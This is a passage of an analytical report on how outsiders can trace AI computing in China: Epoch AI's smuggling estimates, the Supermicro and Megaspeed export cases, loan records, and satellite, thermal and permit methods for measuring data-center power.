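This kind of research can also make its sources disappear. In the spring of 2023, foreign subscribers lost access to parts of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, and to some company records in Wind, a financial data service. CNA's *Intersections* (2023), a news digest on Chinese technology acquisition, described a wider crackdown that August on Chinese people and companies that shared sensitive data with foreigners.

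Press reports at the time suggested that American think-tank studies, including CSET's, had helped provoke the restrictions. That is plausible, because the studies had shown Chinese officials how much foreigners could learn from ordinary records. But China had been tightening its data laws since 2021, so it might have restricted access anyway.

The research continued despite the restrictions. CSET's two larger sets of notices run to the end of 2024, and Cheung was still reading new tenders in 2025. But the requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online. Partly for that reason, and partly because the documents are sensitive, their study does not say which request each quotation comes from. Readers therefore cannot check the quotations for themselves, a problem that also affected the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending.

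A closed database is less informative than the gap Flyorov noticed. He could see that papers on one subject had stopped while other physics papers kept appearing. When a government cuts off a whole database, harmless records disappear along with sensitive ones, and an observer can't tell which it wanted to hide. Finding nothing in Chinese records is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2022.

### Sixteen chips and a satellite

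On December 3, 2026, CNBC reported that Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese satellite company, had used Nvidia chips to train an AI system that could identify military targets. The company had also built a satellite that Iran's Revolutionary Guard later acquired. Tesari, a private intelligence firm, found the documents behind the report, according to Israel National News' *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (2026).

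The company itself had published many of the details 17 months earlier. In *CGEarthEye*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) described a family of five AI models that interpret satellite images. They trained the models for 150 days on 15 million images, using 16 of Nvidia's A800 chips. They also listed the processors, memory and network cables. Researchers often publish such details so that others can judge their results. *CGEarthEye* notes, for example, that a rival model needed more than 80 servers with eight chips each.

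No other method in the earlier cases could have found this project. Even at the rated power of an H100 server, 16 chips would draw about 20 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of the smallest load a satellite survey can reliably detect. The project was also far from the frontier. Running at top speed for 150 days, 16 A800s could perform about 6.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the 10²⁷ at which two draft AI agreements would ban a training run.

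The paper also gives good evidence of capability. In one test, a model found about 83% of the 253 construction cranes in images of a Shenzhen district, and about 95% of the objects it marked as cranes were cranes. The published tests were civilian, but a model that can find cranes can be trained to find other things, and one of the public image collections the team used includes airplanes and ships. Yi and colleagues also list "national security surveillance" among the uses of the company's satellites.

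It is less clear whether anyone broke the law. Nvidia could sell A800s to commercial customers in China until the United States restricted them in 2023, but never to military ones. CNBC could not establish when Chang Guang got the chips, and Nvidia said that its shipments had followed the rules and that it stopped selling the A800 in 2023. The training images described in the paper include some from every quarter of 2023, so training on the full set can't have begun much before the end of that year, and it must have finished by the time the paper appeared in July 2025. So Chang Guang probably used the chips after the restrictions took effect, but it could have bought them earlier or rented them.

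Whether Iran benefited from the model is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2026 that the Revolutionary Guard had bought a Chinese satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch American bases. China's Foreign Ministry denied this. In May the United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang for supplying satellite intelligence that helped Iran attack American forces. But The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) notes that the available records don't establish that Iran used this model to monitor the bases. Iranian analysts could have studied the images by eye or with other software. Investigators would need records of Chang Guang's dealings with its customers to settle this, and a company has much less reason to publish those than its test scores.

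## Counting AI chips smuggled into China

Chang Guang's 16 chips are known because the company's researchers listed them, but smugglers don't disclose their shipments, so estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China have to rely on the part of the trade that has been discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what Elon Musk's xAI owned at the time, and would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

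### Where the supply chain is narrow

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the restricted chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 Commerce required a license for the H20 too, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. Commerce dropped that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

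Very few companies are involved in producing these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and a few companies such as AMD and Google design most of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory they need, called high-bandwidth memory. Someone with access to these companies' records could count the chips leaving the factory.

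Chips get much harder to count after they leave the factory. Factory records would show how many exist, but not where they are now. Server makers build the chips into machines, distributors and cloud companies buy the machines, and some of those buyers resell them. The largest smuggling cases concern chips that had already gone through an apparently legal sale.

### Estimating from known cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One method starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain, and the other starts with resale inside China. Every chip that smugglers deliver goes through both steps, so the two methods should give similar answers. Neither covers chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. American rules generally allowed such rentals when the estimate came out in April 2026.

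For the diversion estimate, Epoch added up allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 282,000 H100e, a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) account for almost 90% of it.

The total needs two corrections. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, which would lower it, and other smuggling has never surfaced, which would raise it. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each correction matters:

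1. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000 H100e.
2. Nobody has proved that any of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Suppose that half did, or 55,500 H100e.
3. The remaining cases add about 30,000, for a sum of 191,500.
4. Epoch's general discount for inaccurate reports has a median of 80%, which leaves about 153,000.
5. Dividing this by the detection rate, here the share of smuggled computing power that the known cases cover, gives the total.

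| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI ran a more detailed calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the total more than any other assumption, and it has the least evidence behind it. Leaving out Megaspeed would lower the 25% row by less than a third, to 435,000, while lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% multiplies the total by 2.5. Epoch chose a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%. It relied partly on analogy with detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It also argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender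 can often reconstruct earlier shipments. That argument is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, and Epoch accepts that it can't tell from the evidence whether the rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

### Estimating from the market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal in China and sellers need customers, so reporters could contact them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

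For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers of smuggled chips, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It took these ranges from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, that would be 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and the final users arrange the rest themselves, so the total would be about 146,000.

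For 2025, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer news reports gave a number. It also allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when the H20 needed a license. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one company sold $400 million of them.

This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much a typical seller sells, and the highest figure assumed for 2024 is almost 60 times the lowest.

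Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than one would expect from 530,000 and 700,000 because both sets include a few very high values that pull the average up. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are independent. But the methods share some evidence, since five small cases appear on both lists and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale may have been in the Supermicro servers that prosecutors later described. The uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published range suggests.

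Epoch compares its results with the CNAS estimate for 2024 and with one by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, which extended the CNAS figure to 2025. The figures are in thousands, with 90% ranges in parentheses:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) |
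| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The similarity is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both later estimates draw on CNAS's. For the whole period, Epoch's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of computing power is 47% higher because it assumes that a larger share of the chips were recent models. Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

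### Supermicro

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only specific amount they give for China. At the average price of computing power in this case, that would be about 29,000 H100e, or a fifth of the 141,000 in Epoch's list.

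According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use as many servers as it bought, but inspectors may not have noticed this when they visited. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it later. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared non-working replicas for both visits. A warehouse count is therefore weak evidence that a customer still has the servers. The sales were far too small to noticeably move Nvidia's share price.

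The public learned of the case on March 19, 2026, when MLex published *US charges 3 people with unlawfully diverting US AI tech to China* (2026). Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before then.

On October 8, 2026, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break the export rules. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

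Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China illegally, but it does not establish that Liaw took part or that all $2.5 billion worth arrived. In a much smaller case, The Wire China reports that a man named Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 chips through a company called Hao Global for around $160 million. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of them, the number that reached China according to the plea agreement. Counting the full order would have overstated the smuggling about fourfold.

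Taiwan has also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, over illegal AI server exports to China, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents Nvidia chips to customers, including the Chinese company Alibaba. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000:

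$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000 \text{ chips unaccounted for}$$

Thairath Online reports that the first number came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, so outsiders could find it themselves. The second came from Nvidia, which could send people into the buildings. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials made a similar comparison and noticed that the importer had brought in more chips than its known data centers could hold.

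The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling. The chips could have been in storage, on their way to a new data center, or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. The customs figures may also include chips that arrived after Nvidia's count.

The government was suspicious well before the public was. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed Huang. The public learned of the suspicions that October from a *New York Times* investigation, which Tom's Hardware describes.

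In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. American companies now need a government license to sell Megaspeed any technology, according to *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026). *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the official reason is a "significant risk" of diversion and that the rule does not say any took place. It also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Singapore's investigation continues. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has said that Huang left in August 2025, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

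Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e in Epoch's list are thus much less certain than the Supermicro figure, for which there is at least an indictment and one guilty plea. According to the joint statement, 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but even convictions in every case would not explain Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.

### Trade records and loan papers

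Researchers without access to warehouses or suspects can search public records, as C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, did in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026). Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Trade data showed another 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Company records also suggested that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

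The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, or roughly one in a thousand of the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered. Kondi acknowledges that the count is almost certainly too low, because it includes only chips that the records mention explicitly. But unlike the far larger criminal cases, the purchase records name the buyers. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry, but none could train a frontier model with a few dozen chips.

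Two months later, Bloomberg reporters found Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center through the paperwork for two loans. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Exporters have always needed an American license to ship Blackwell chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said the chips were too big to smuggle, since a rack is the size of a gigantic refrigerator and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

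The documents included the rack's serial number. The reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte would not say who first bought it, and how it reached China is still unclear. Papers for the second loan, which Shanghai Kezhan took out in late 2025, described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200 chips.

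A borrower has to describe its collateral precisely enough for a lender to claim it. Because Chinese law doesn't forbid owning the chips, the companies had little reason to hide them from a Chinese lender. A Shanghai government agency owned one of the two lenders, so at least part of the local government could have known about the hardware a year before the American public did.

The link to Megaspeed is weaker. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) notes that a Tokyo firm owns most of Shanghai Kezhan and that Alice Huang controls this firm, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin. But Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent the hardware, and Shanghai Shuoyao says its dealings with Megaspeed were ordinary business. Reporters also had an unusual reason to examine the site that month, because Nvidia's chief executive had briefly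 lost his job over a scandal involving Alice Huang. Other data centers with similar loan papers may never attract that much attention.

The identified hardware is also a small part of the estimated trade. The GB300 rack and the H200 servers would amount to about 440 H100e, less than a thousandth of the total, if each H200 server held the usual eight chips and the GB300s performed like the Blackwell processors in Colossus 2.

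### How long exposure took

The delay between shipment and public exposure was often close to a year, and sometimes much longer:

| Case | Shipments or purchases | Public exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Late April to mid-May 2025, for the $510 million | March 19, 2026 | 10–11 months |
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2023 on; no date for the missing chips | October 2025 | Up to about two years |
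| C4ADS, universities | July 2025 to January 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 7–14 months |
| C4ADS, trade shipments | 2023 to 2025 | September 9, 2026 | 8 months to more than 3 years |
| Shanghai, GB200 server | In China by late 2025 | November 27, 2026 | About a year |
| Shanghai, GB300 rack | Arrival date unknown | November 27, 2026 | Unknown |

These delays cover only exposed shipments, so the typical smuggled chip has stayed hidden for longer. They also measure when the public found out, and a government can learn sooner. The Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed at least nine months before the *New York Times* wrote about it. A government that acts on early suspicions can stop later shipments even if it can't recover earlier ones.

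Ten months could be enough for a covert AI program, since the first cluster at Colossus 2 took less than eight months to build. A developer that already had a building and received its chips in May 2025 could have trained a large model before prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

### Finding the trade without finding the users

Investigators used scattered evidence to establish that the trade existed, identify some of its main channels and estimate its size to within a factor of two or three. They drew on customs data, site inspections, court cases, advertisements and loan papers, and it is hard to keep a large trade out of all of these at once. Anyone relying on only one of these sources would have missed most of what is now known.

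Still, if the detection rate is 25%, three-quarters of the smuggled computing power, or about 500,000 H100e, is missing from the publicly known cases. That is nearly half the capacity of the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2. Analysts can estimate this quantity only by assuming a detection rate, so they can't say whether it is scattered among hundreds of companies or one buyer has a large share.

Many sellers described orders of a few hundred chips, which suggests that the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. But the two largest cases each involved tens of thousands of chips, and neither has led to a public list of final users. The best-identified buyers are the universities and the two Shanghai companies, whose known holdings are tiny. A broker also arranged a mid-sized order, worth $120 million, for a Chinese electrical appliance company. Epoch AI notes that the order was large enough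 for Nvidia to send staff to inspect the installation. Such a buyer probably had an ordinary commercial purpose, but an observer could not tell that from the order alone.

The 25% figure describes the share of smuggled computing power that appears in known cases, not the chance of discovering a secret program. Investigators can expose a smuggler without learning what the customers did with the chips.

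A Chinese government program might not need smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's central estimate, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power came from legal imports and domestic factories, and export investigators have little reason to trace those chips. An agreement that required every owner to account for its hardware would let inspectors apply the Megaspeed subtraction to legal chips too. Without such an agreement, investigators' best remaining lead is the chips' electricity use. At a thousand H100e per megawatt, the chips unaccounted for in the known cases would need about 500 MW.

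## Finding AI data centers by satellite, permit and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data center has to release outdoors, so satellite images of the cooling equipment can reveal a site's power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images for Epoch AI to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that its AI buildings could supply up to 286 MW of IT power and that the chips running there had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

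The campus is publicly known, and officials held a ceremony when workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Outsiders wanted to know its scale.

### From cooling towers to chips

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but the roofs differ. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Neither roof changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably has no powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with closely packed cooling equipment, two in the West zone and two in the South.

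They then converted the cooling equipment into megawatts:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{heat each unit can remove}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate the heat per unit from the type of cooling, the floor space, and the number and width of the fans. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

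A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

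The method can also fail badly. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because Epoch's staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Even when the type of cooling unit is identified correctly, a unit can remove as little as half or as much as twice the heat the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another power figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so errors at a new site may be larger.

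Cottier and Bye also had to judge which buildings were running. They looked for finished exteriors, parked cars and water vapor above the cooling towers. Colored "ghosts" around a fan also show that it is turning, because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

These signs give only rough dates. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a crane still stood over one South zone building on March 5, 2026, and the building's fans were turning on May 12. The building could have started operating at any time in those ten weeks. Turning fans also don't show how many of the racks inside contain servers. For that, Epoch used a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which covers the whole Horinger development area and may not be right for Huawei's buildings.

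Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened, mostly Ascend 910Cs. Based on Huawei's disclosures, one 910C equals about 0.76 H100e.

| Step | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity to IT power | 286 MW in four buildings | About 200 to 400 MW, if the error is within Epoch's usual factor of 1.4 |
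| Allowing for empty racks | 216 MW | Occupancy rate is for the wider area |
| Buildings now running | 170 MW in three buildings | Images are weeks or months apart |
| Number of chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Chip types inferred from sales dates |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 36,000 to 141,000 (90% range) |

The last range corresponds to 3 to 13% of the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2, so Horinger is almost certainly much smaller, but the 7% could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Cottier and Bye checked whether Huawei had sold enough chips and found that Horinger would need about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. This makes the estimate plausible but is not an independent test, because they had used the same sales data to choose the chips.

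Much of the gap with Colossus 2 comes from the chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly two-fifths of Colossus 2's rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. They were right about chips, but the Omaha result suggests they were too pessimistic about power, at least where the cooling equipment is visible.

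### Counting turbines by their heat

Heat can also expose a false statement about a well-known site. In 2024 xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, and brought in gas turbines to help power it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) shows how little outsiders knew at first. The center, a nonprofit legal group, had asked for documents about the turbines several times and received nothing relevant. A press report about the type of turbine was apparently based on satellite images posted by someone unconnected to the company.

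xAI later applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April 2025 the center photographed the site from a plane and counted 35, which could together generate up to 421 MW, according to De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, passed on the company's reply that only 15 of them were running.

An ordinary photograph could not settle that, so the center sent up a plane with a thermal camera. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that the images showed 33 turbines giving off heat. The center was campaigning against the permit and had an interest in a high count, but hot turbines are easy to count in a thermal image. The images did not show how many hours a day the turbines ran or at what load, so nobody could read the site's power use directly from them.

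The turbines kept running after they were discovered. County officials said they needed no permit, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long said that such turbines need one. On July 2 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Thermal images from the previous day showed 24 still on site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. Civil rights and environmental groups appealed the permit two weeks later. In January 2026 the EPA confirmed that even temporary turbines need permits, according to the NAACP (2026), one of the groups involved.

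A similar dispute followed in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2. The news outlet Floodlight filmed the turbines with a thermal camera on a drone and found more than a dozen of 27 unpermitted turbines running, according to its article *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. State regulators said the turbines needed no permit for their first year because they stood on trailers. In March 2026 the state approved 41 more.

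The NAACP sued in April over the original 27 turbines (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). On October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Campaigners could fly over Memphis because the United States allows it. A foreign government can close its airspace, but it can't keep out satellites, some of which now carry thermal cameras. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a heat image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution (SatVu, 2025). It showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site's owner mines bitcoin, and heat alone would not have distinguished its mining machines from AI chips.

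### What permits and grid records add

In the United States, developers need permits for much of what later appears in satellite images. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a useful estimate of its peak power. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Some grid operators also report large new connections.

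Epoch AI used several such sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Its six estimates of each building's power, based on evidence such as the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW. The methods have different weaknesses, so such close agreement makes a large error unlikely.

Documents can also reveal plans before there is anything to photograph. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained papers in which xAI's consultants described on-site power for its second Memphis data center. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* reports that the planned output would have required 40 to 90 turbines. But the plans changed, and by December xAI had installed its 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven instead.

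Permit records can also understate what a site contains. The application for Colossus 1 covered fewer than half of the turbines running there. At the largest AI sites, backup generators increasingly cover only part of the load, so an analyst who relied on them would underestimate the site's power. A classified program would probably keep its applications out of public databases.

Outsiders have fewer documents to work with in China, though some local notices help. Epoch estimated the opening date of Horinger's fourth building partly from a local government announcement that the builders had filed their completion papers in September 2026. But Epoch had no generator permits to check its power estimate against, and Chinese substations are often inside buildings, where satellites can't see them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds that most of the primary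 sources are in Chinese and that several of the largest data center landlords have never gone public. The biggest tenant, ByteDance, is also private and files no annual report with American regulators.

Everlyn and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted more than 1,000 facilities and estimate their capacity at over 24 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis sells the full count, so the public can't check it building by building, and the firm benefits from making rival estimates look poor.

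Some of the disagreement may be about what to include. The 24-gigawatt figure excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. Including both would roughly triple the total. The figure also covers data centers of all kinds, many of which have empty space.

Estimates of AI computing alone vary less, but still widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand for AI services to estimate a total of between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100e, depending mainly on how much of the time the chips are busy. Horinger's 81,000 H100e could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 15% of the national total. The total is too uncertain for anyone to find a secret site by subtracting the known ones from it.

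### Searching without an address

At Horinger and Memphis, the analysts already knew where to look. Most of Epoch AI's other discoveries also began with a published lead. It found a few by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites that its staff noticed while looking for one of Meta's. In November 2025 Epoch estimated that its map covered 15% of the world's AI computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year of searching has raised that to 46%.

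Searching all of China by satellite without leads would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so photographing the whole country once would cost at least about $144 million. An analyst would need new images regularly because Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under a year. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they still have to examine the images.

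Software can do some of that work. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI models could identify types of infrastructure in free satellite images in which each pixel covers 10 meters. For data centers, the models reached an F1 score of 77.6%, a measure that combines the share of real data centers found with the share of identifications that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the models would miss more than a fifth of data centers, and more than a fifth of their identifications would be wrong.

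A real search would produce many more false alarms than the test did. The test used only pictures of infrastructure such as airports, power plants and data centers. It had no category for warehouses or factories, which look much more like data centers than airports or power plants do.

The usual estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers down to 10 MW comes from a single test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

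Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in the test or the false-alarm rate. A perfect score on a small sample proves much less than one on a large sample. If the classifier finds all *n* sites, the lowest detection rate that fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level is:

$$\text{lowest detection rate} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Large sites in the test, all found | Lowest detection rate that fits |
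|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |

By the same reasoning, missing four small sites out of four is consistent with a detection rate as high as 53% for small sites.

The missing false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 492,000 American commercial buildings in Parshall's study, an inspector would have to rule out about 4,900 buildings. At 0.1%, it would still be about 490. Without this rate, nobody can say whether the classifier would be useful in a national search.

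Detection should get harder as sites shrink to around 10 MW, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the data center fits into a 12-meter container, with cooling units like those on shops and offices.

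Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans on the outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI can't estimate the power of these buildings with its cooling model, though its staff can often recognize the design. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

### The unknown tenant

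Epoch AI could only guess who would use the data center in Cedar Rapids. It is also unsure who uses Google's Omaha site, where the cooling estimate matched the permit almost exactly. Epoch's *Google Omaha* lists the site's power (237 MW), computing capacity (199,000 H100e) and chip types, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

Renting makes this problem common. By SemiAnalysis's count, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity but rents nearly all of it, so property records would mostly list other companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes similar arrangements abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 B200 chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e, nearly half of Horinger's capacity, but a photograph would show only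 a Japanese data center. These deals were legal and not especially secret when Carnegie described them in May 2026, and journalists and researchers learned of them from business sources.

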